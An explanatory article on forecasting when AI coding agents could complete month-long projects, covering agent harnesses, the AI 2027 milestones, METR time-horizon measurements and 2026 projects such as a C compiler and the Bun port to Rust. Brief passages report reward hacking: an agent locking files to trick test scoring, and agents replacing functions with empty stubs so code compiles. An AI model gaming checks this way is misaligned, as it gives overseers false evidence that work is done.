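# What it would take for an AI to be a superhuman coder on month-long tasks

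## What counts as a superhuman coder, and what is a month-long task?

A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined the term exactly in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Forecasters treat its arrival as a turning point because AI companies make progress largely by writing code. Engineers write the programs that prepare training data, run experiments and measure the results, so an AI that took over this work could help companies develop better AI sooner.

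Much of the disagreement about how close AI is to being a superhuman coder is about the length of tasks. Fixing one bug and building a system over several weeks are both coding, but building the system takes abilities that fixing a bug hardly uses. Forecasters have often used a month of skilled human work as the mark of a hard project, but both "month-long" and "task" need careful definition.

### How a coding agent works

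The systems in question are coding agents. Each combines a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, with tools that let it do more than answer. The model writes a request to open a file, change a line or run a command, and ordinary software carries out the request.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds either with a final message or with a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times for a single request, until the model produces a message with no tool request in it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives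 a small case. Told to fix some failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. (Tests here are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.)

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, enforces rules about which actions need a person's permission, and can start helper agents for parts of a job. It also manages the context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its recent models in Claude Code, or about 2,500 pages by its rule of thumb.

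Every file the agent reads and every result it gets back takes up room in the context window, and a long project can fill the window many times over. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point. A new session starts with none of the earlier conversation, although the agent can keep notes in files, and Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines of its own memory file at the start of each session. On the twentieth day of a project, the agent therefore has only what a summary or note preserved from the first day, plus what it can work out by rereading the code. A human engineer forgets things too, but can remember earlier work without relying on notes.

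Some of a model's coding skill comes from the text its developers first trained it on. More comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developers adjust it towards whatever scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple version of this for a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on about 280 real bugs from public software projects. The model issues commands, sees the output and eventually submits a fix. The reward is 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 otherwise, even if the fix was nearly right.

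The tasks have to be neither too easy nor too hard, because if all the attempts at a problem earn the same score, the score can't separate the better ones from the worse. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dropped problems that the model already solved and, in most stages of training, problems that it never solved. Scores can also mislead. In the logs behind *What Broke & Why*, the agent tried commands that lock files against changes, which can jam the test environment or trick the scoring. Getting a high score in a way the task-setter did not intend is called reward hacking, and it is a persistent risk of training against automatic checks.

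### Superhuman coder and automated coder

The full definition of a superhuman coder replaces the short description's "much faster and more cheaply" with three numbers. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Suppose a company employs 100 research engineers. To have a superhuman coder, it would need to run 3,000 agents at once on a twentieth of its computing power, and each agent would have to finish in about five hours and twenty minutes a job that takes the best engineer 160 hours. If the work divided perfectly, the agents would match the output of 90,000 copies of the best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic measure speed by finished tasks, so the time an agent spends repairing its code counts as part of the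 task. The agents must also handle tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

The definition of a superhuman coder covers implementing experiments but not research taste, the skill of thinking up experiments and deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not require it. Their estimates of the effect on research were modest given the size of the workforce, because experiments still use scarce computing power and somebody still has to choose good ones. Jurkovic's median guess was that progress in AI algorithms would go 5.5 times as fast with superhuman coders, and Lifland's was 8.5 times.

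The automated coder is a weaker milestone, and since December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has made it the main focus of its forecasts. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The precise test is a thought experiment in which the project loses all its human coders and the AI can use 5% of the computing power. The AI passes if the project would move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

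Both wordings describe a break-even point, where the AI is worth as much as the existing staff, including the average engineers. Neither includes a factor of 30. A company could in principle reach this point with agents that do some jobs clumsily, as long as they do enough other jobs quickly.

The automated coder must also handle long and awkward projects, because no human coders remain to take them on. The AI Futures Project itself ties the milestone to AIs doing the full range of coding tasks alone. The two milestones therefore differ greatly in speed, cost and quality, but less in the kinds of ability they require, since both need AI that can somehow complete long projects.

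### What makes a task a month long

A work-month is about 160 hours of human work, or four 40-hour weeks. (The forecasters' 2,000-hour work-year gives 167 hours, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A month-long task is one that would take a skilled person that long, however long an AI spends on it.

Companies often announce how many hours or days an agent ran without help, which is easy to confuse with the length of the task in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI agents are, uses human working time. It defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%, so the time horizon measures difficulty rather than running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one that runs for an afternoon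 may have done a week of human work. One that runs for a month may have spent most of that time making no progress.

A collection of small jobs does not make a long task either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats searching a ten-million-word text for a few hidden facts the same way. In both cases, many people could work on the pieces at once without knowing what the others had found. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Many real projects fall between the two. They can be divided, but only after someone has worked out how, and that may be the hardest part of the project.

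How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR gets most of its task lengths by paying skilled contractors to attempt the work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The contractors have little or no background in the work, so METR compares its figures to what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and acknowledges that people who do equivalent work every day would probably be faster. The gap could be wide on a large codebase, where a newcomer might spend half a month learning how the existing system works and why it was built that way, which an insider would already know.

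This matters for the superhuman coder because the AI is compared with the company's best engineer, who is an insider. Reliably finishing tasks that take a newcomer a month is weaker evidence of superhuman coding than finishing tasks that take that engineer a month.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose a month as a matter of judgement. It felt to them about right for the low end of difficult coding projects, within a range from a few hours to six work-months, and they guessed that a real superhuman coder would end up able to handle projects of about six months. In a second forecasting method, which extends METR's trend line directly, Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was 1.5 months and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland estimated six months for real work, and most of the ten years was an allowance for test tasks being tidier. By 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite time horizon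 corresponds to an automated coder. Month-long projects are still a useful test, because an AI that cannot do them is very unlikely to be a superhuman coder, though one that can do them under test conditions may still be some way off.

### The ladder of milestones

Lifland and Jurkovic laid out a series of milestones to describe what else is missing. Each keeps the requirements of the previous milestone and adds another. All milestones up to the fifth require success on 80% of projects that take people about a month, at no more than human cost and at least human speed.

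1. The AI can build a wide variety of software for AI research, changing up to 10,000 lines of code in files that total up to 20,000 lines. It gets clear instructions, tests and other trustworthy feedback.
2. The changes exceed 20,000 lines, and the files involved total more than 500,000.
3. The tests are gone, and in place of clear instructions there is only a vague, high-level description of what the project should deliver.
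4. The work spans several codebases that have to fit together, such as a large training pipeline, an experiment pipeline and a data-analysis pipeline.
5. The projects are the very ones that engineers pursue inside leading AI companies, with all the specialised knowledge that these involve.
6. The AI does all of this fast and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 agents for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast.

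The sixth step is followed by a last, unnamed one for difficulties that nobody has thought of, and the superhuman coder arrives only after that. The forecasters also estimated how many months of AI progress each step would take, but those estimates are separate from the wording and more doubtful.

The first milestone's line counts are only rough. Eight-hour test tasks typically involve changing about 250 lines in files of about 500 lines. A work-month is twenty times longer, so strict scaling would give 5,000 and 10,000 lines, half of what the milestone specifies. This discrepancy matters little because lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty. For example, a ten-line change to a training program can take a week to get right.

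The order is also partly a convenience, since Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as strictly harder than the last so that they could add up the times between them. Real systems can improve in several ways at once, or out of order. METR says agents already finish many tasks several times faster than people, which suggests that some of the speed required for the last milestone came early. An AI might also handle enormous codebases long before anyone would trust it with a vague request.

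### A month's work from two sentences

In a hypothetical project with these demands, an engineer at an AI company gets this message from the head of a research team: "Please turn the coding data from our different groups into one clean training set for the next model. Nothing from our test sets should be in it."

The job would take a good engineer about a work-month and some 8,000 lines of code. In the first week, the engineer tracks down the datasets, asks their owners what is in them, and settles on a common format. In the second week, the engineer writes programs to convert each dataset, and in the third, a program to check for leaked test questions. In the last week, the engineer processes everything, trains a small model on the result as a trial, and writes instructions for whoever takes over the system.

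Real pipelines of this kind are similar. Chang and colleagues merged 17 public datasets into about nine million examples, converted them all to one format, and removed 4,187 that overlapped with test questions or were too similar to them.

With a detailed specification and a full set of tests, the invented project would be on the first rung of the ladder. As the message is written, the project is as vague as those on the third rung. If the engineer also had to rewrite the training pipeline that reads the data, the project would start to resemble those on the fourth.

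Planning, in this project, means ordering the work so that it can be finished with the time and machines available. Suppose processing the full data occupies a computer cluster for a weekend, and the budget allows three such runs. A sensible engineer tests everything on a small sample first and keeps one run in reserve for a mistake that only appears at full size, rather than spending three weeks perfecting the converters and discovering on the last Friday that the screen does not work. A superhuman coder is supposed to finish the month's work in about five hours, but its speed would not shorten the weekend-long runs. The definition leaves open how to count this waiting time, but an agent that needed one full run would plainly beat one that needed three.

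Persistence means keeping track of the goal, and of what the work has already turned up, until the end. In the first week, a colleague mentions in passing that one of the test sets appears in the files under an old name. The engineer has to use that information in the leak screen in week three and again in the final check in week four. An agent may have compressed its history many times by then, and a summary that kept the request but dropped the remark would look adequate. Persistence also means going back to fix earlier work. If the trial model keeps producing answers with no last line, the cause may be a converter from the second week. The engineer then has to repair it and redo everything that came after, even though the deadline is close and the dataset looks finished.

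Judgement is deciding what is good enough when no test settles it. The message doesn't define "clean" data, so the agent has to decide whether to keep near-duplicates, or working code with a rude comment in it. The leak screen makes this harder because it will flag thousands of examples that merely resemble test questions. Chang and colleagues found 11,874 apparent matches with one coding benchmark, traced them to generic testing code in a single task, and kept them. Deleting them would have wasted good data, but if they had been real leaks, keeping them would have made the model's later scores on that benchmark worthless. An automatic check that required zero flagged examples would not have helped anyone decide, since an agent could pass it by loosening the screen.

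## How long are the tasks that AI systems can complete on tests?

On tests, the best AI systems of late 2026 can complete coding tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, though not reliably. A work-month is only four times as long, and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months. Nearly all such figures are based on METR's time horizons. How far they can be trusted for month-long tasks depends on how METR measures time horizons and how good the measurements are for the longest tasks.

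### From human times to a time horizon

METR first times its contractors, who average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, as they attempt each task as fast as they can. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

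The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR tests the model on a small practice set, chooses a harness, and starts six runs on each task in the main set, for a total of about a thousand runs. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. A program scores the results, and reviewers check the suspicious successes.

That leaves METR with a human time and a success rate for every task. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, but individual tasks scatter widely, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

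p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, so a larger β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It excludes any benchmark on which most models have a β below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful.

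An invented example shows how the fit works. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts each at tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours, and succeeds 80, 54 and 25 times. Its odds of success are 80/20 = 4, 54/46 = 1.17 and 25/75 = 0.33, and their natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.16 and −1.10. The logarithm falls by about 1.24 each time the task length quadruples, or doubles twice, so β, the drop per doubling, is about 0.62. Starting from 1.39 at one hour, the line reaches zero (even odds) after 1.39 ÷ 0.62 = 2.24 doublings. The agent's 50% time horizon is therefore 2^2.24 = 4.7 hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour. On the same curve, its chance of finishing a 160-hour task would be about 4%.

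A proper fit uses the h and β that make all the observed results most probable, but these numbers are so regular that the answer would hardly change. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. At the typical value of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. When GPT-5's horizon stood at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. We should therefore expect an agent with a one-week horizon to complete some month-long tasks and repeatedly fail some day-long ones.

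### The record since March 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. They also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In early 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 it was 89 days. Some of the apparent speedup came from the choice of tasks. On the larger set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

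The table gives readings on the larger set. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
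| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR gets the intervals by repeating the fit on many random resamplings of its tasks and runs. The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because, as Lee explains, METR can only place a model's ability between the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who warned against relying on the exact figure because the measurement is "extremely noisy".

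The difficulty of the long tasks was uncertain because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that would take a person eight hours or more.

By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. From then on, a higher estimate would have depended mostly on how the curve extended beyond the tasks.

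METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the new suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original. It also adds more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement, and models do worse on these open-ended tasks. The main result, which Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays from the news site The Information, is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

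The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, is less of a change than it may look beside the seven months of the original paper. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time of METR's earlier plot, which matches the 131-day doubling time since 2023. The main change is longer tasks, but the new suite has the same weakness as the old one. Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates, so "about a work week" is the judgement of people who mostly had not seen anyone do the task.

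A rough check gives a similar answer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. The check is only partly independent, because converting index scores into hours relies on METR's earlier horizons.

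### How many doublings to a month?

If a work week is 40 hours and the figure refers to 50% success, like METR's other headline figures, then 160 hours is two doublings away.

The 80% horizon matters more here because Lifland and Jurkovic set even the first of their milestones at 80% success. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 5.3 doublings short of a work-month. For the newer models, a fifth of 40 hours would be eight hours, or 4.3 doublings short. Naam's own comparison, which extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark scores, implies about nine hours for OpenAI's models, though Naam does not believe the result applies to real work.

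How long that would take, counting from November 2026, depends on which doubling time continues:

| Doubling time | Period or source | 160 hours at 50% | 160 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit since 2024 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 7 months | 16 months |
| 131 days | METR's fit since 2023 | 9 months | 19 months |
| 196 days | METR's fit since 2019 | 13 months | 28 months |

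If recent growth continued, agents would have a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's that take a person a month of work around the middle of 2027, and an 80% success rate in early 2028. This simple extrapolation relies on many assumptions.

The projection assumes that the starting figure is right. The interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, and nothing suggests that estimates for tasks several times longer are much tighter. But because growth is exponential, such errors move the projected date less than one might expect. If the true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, the date would slip by one doubling time, which is under four months at the latest pace.

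A larger correction is needed because METR times newcomers rather than a company's best engineer. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. At ten times, a month of the specialist's work would be 1,600 hours on METR's scale. That would add 3.3 doublings, or about a year, and move the 80% date to early 2029.

The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which bends upwards faster. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, but it points out that a curve that will level off looks just like an exponential early on, and that tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. On this evidence, growth could either slow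 down or speed up between week-long and month-long tasks.

### What the critics dispute

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unlike real work that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace people who do such work. Much of the support for this comes from METR's own list of differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and sensible value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. The training-set project in the previous section has all of the difficulties that are missing or rare in these tasks.

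METR mostly agrees with Witkin about the facts. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and it says that performance drops substantially when it scores their work holistically rather than by algorithm. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. The dispute is therefore about whether agents' horizon on messy work is a constant fraction of their horizon on tests. If it is always a quarter, agents will reach a one-month horizon on real projects two doublings later than on tests, or about seven months at the recent pace. If the fraction keeps shrinking, as Naam argues from companies' internal records, the test trend is little help in predicting when agents will be able to complete real month-long projects.

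Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's contractors are not typical, since most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but that is hardly a fault when the comparison is with engineers at AI companies. The small sample is more of a problem. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to see how much it matters. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from very few attempts or from a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings.

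Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Leaving them out understates the AI systems' abilities, because a task that defeats several people is harder than the times of those who succeeded would suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, METR's time estimates for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the horizons have grown faster than METR's figures show.

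In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result, Marcus criticises the use of a 50% success rate. He argues that reliability has always been generative AI's weak point, and that a graph of the task lengths at which models succeed half the time does not address it. METR also publishes 80% horizons and says their trend is very similar, so the growth is not an artefact of the 50% threshold. But the 80% horizons are much shorter, and horizons at the reliability people expect of engineers would be far shorter still. With β at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a week would have a 99% horizon of 12 minutes.

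That last figure should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates far from the middle of the fitted curve. METR declines to report 99% horizons for related reasons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But Marcus has a good point about the ceiling. Even if Mythos had "broken" the graph at 50%, the same tasks were still more than long enough to measure its horizon at 80%. The four-hour figure lies well within the range of METR's tasks, so it is the more reliable of the two estimates from that spring. It is also the more relevant one for a superhuman coder.

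Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and harnesses, rather than from larger models. That matters for predicting future gains, but the existing gains still count, because a superhuman coder would be a whole system that includes its harness. The harness also affects test scores. When METR moved to new evaluation software, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

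The standard fit also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI, which is open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the data on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs solved it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

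This weakens the long historical trend more than the recent one. GPT-4 started at the bottom of the easy stretch, so some of the growth over the next two years was easier to achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch, and the leading horizon still rose from one hour to about 12 in roughly a year. That is three and a half doublings in the range where Fithian found them to be nearly equal in size. Whether they stay equal between 40 and 160 hours is unknown, because the data contained hardly any tasks that long. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more radical objection that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius for temperature. A forecast could still be right, since it needs only the trend in measured hours to continue. But inferring that the last two doublings will take no more ingenuity than the previous two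 relies on something nobody has measured.

AI companies may also be training their models for the test, even if they don't mean to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, mainly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that companies buy or generate training material of both kinds. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's horizon noticeably. The larger task sets of 2026 make that harder. Some of the overlap between training material and test is also harmless here, because a superhuman coder would be used for machine-learning engineering, though not for cybersecurity puzzles.

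Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it changed or removed some that were easy to reward-hack. For each new model, METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for suspect successes, and several reviewers then decide which ones to rescore. Published horizons therefore depend partly on these decisions. A few wrong decisions would hardly change the estimate on one-hour tasks, where there are many runs, but among the longest tasks, rescoring a few successes as failures could shift it by hours. Reviewers also have more places to miss a shortcut in a long piece of software.

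### Can anyone measure a horizon of a month?

Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person, and some of the attempts would fail. This helps explain why METR has turned to estimates of how long tasks take. A 160-hour horizon based on such estimates would depend heavily on how well experts can guess the length of projects that nobody has carried out in that form.

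Even with unlimited money to time people on month-long tasks, it isn't clear what the times would measure. A contractor who is new to the code at the start knows it well by the last week, so the total combines a newcomer's hours with hours closer to an insider's. Few month-long projects would meet METR's requirement that a task be a single coherent piece of work with clear instructions and a clear test of success. If four engineers could divide up a project and finish it in a week and a half, it isn't obvious where it belongs on METR's scale, because the work still takes more than 160 hours in total but doesn't require anyone to keep a single problem in mind for a month.

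## Have AI systems already finished projects of a month or more?

AI systems have already finished some kinds of project that long. During 2026, agents completed several pieces of software that would probably have taken a person months without AI, and two that would have taken a team a year or more. In nearly every case the agents had an existing program to imitate or a large set of tests to check their work against, and in the largest projects an engineer set up the work and supervised it. These successes are therefore mainly evidence about the first two of Lifland and Jurkovic's milestones, which assume clear instructions and trustworthy tests.

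### Rebuilding programs from the outside

The most controlled evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The benchmark has 25 existing programs for agents to rebuild, ranging from small Unix utilities to biology tools and interpreters for programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent has no internet access and never sees the original source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. If the documentation is unclear about how the program prints a date, for example, the agent can enter a date and look at the output.

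To pass, the agent's version must print exactly what the original prints on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so a program that only looked up the expected answers would fail. It also scores the code in an environment without the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting a program that just calls the original. When the researchers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

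Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a person without AI 2 to 17 weeks, or half a work-month to just over four work-months. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. This counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule, though few employers would consider it one.

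The human times are guesses. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, said on an Epoch AI podcast that nobody had data on how long people take. He estimated several weeks for another program of about 16,000 lines, but called that extremely speculative. A second doubt is that the original code was probably in the models' training data, since all but a few of the programs are open source. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for their success. However, Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

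According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark in June 2026, at 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest ones would take weeks to months of human work. One of the largest programs in the benchmark is Apple's programming language Pkl, whose original version has roughly 100,000 lines. The 19-day run in The Decoder's title cost $2,600, far more than most benchmarks allow for a task. Opus 4.7 is no longer among the best models, so agents could probably score higher than 56% by the end of the year, although Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

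In April, METR's notice *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was then about 12 hours. Both findings can be right, because an agent rebuilding a program has an unusually complete description of what it has to produce.

### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks without internet access, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three families of processor, along with several databases and the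 game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Carlini chose the goal and some of the design but spent most of his effort on the tests. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs, and added a new test whenever he saw the agents repeat a mistake. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block those changes.

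When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random share of the files with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in that share, so each agent could look for different bugs. The method depended on a good C compiler already existing.

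The new compiler can't yet replace GCC. Its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, were still buggy. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, its output was over 60 kilobytes where Linux allows 32, so it calls GCC instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs frequently broke something else. Adamczewski had the impression that Carlini stopped because progress seemed to be stalling, but didn't know Carlini's actual criteria. The agents very nearly finished the task if it was to compile Linux, but they were some way off if it was to build a compiler that people would choose over GCC.

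Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he concluded that automating coding makes software design and long-term maintenance more important.

Willison also likened the compiler to FastRender, a web browser that Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, had its agents write in January 2026. Both kinds of software have public standards and finished rivals to compare them with. But a browser also has to display millions of messy pages acceptably, quickly and safely. A test suite checks that much less well than it checks whether a C program compiles.

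### Porting software that people use

The two largest projects were ports, in which agents translated a working program from one language into another. One was Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents ported all 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so the port was also a demonstration of the company's own product.

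Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two more agents reviewed each translation, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

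Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and usually fixed problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than the code. At one point, agents that had been told to make everything compile replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running. The suite had about 60,000 tests, which made over a million individual checks on each system.

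Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Another came from a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of released versions. The check also did work the feature needed, so the feature worked in development but broke for users. The tests missed such faults because they covered only what Bun's developers had thought to test over five years, and users rely on more than that.

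The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code. Maintenance should be fairly easy at first, since Sumner deliberately kept the old structure and engineers who know the Zig code can follow the Rust. But keeping that structure also means people had made most of the design decisions before the agents began.

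GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about three and a half months. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during that time. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 sets of changes, which GitHub checked with automated tests and human review.

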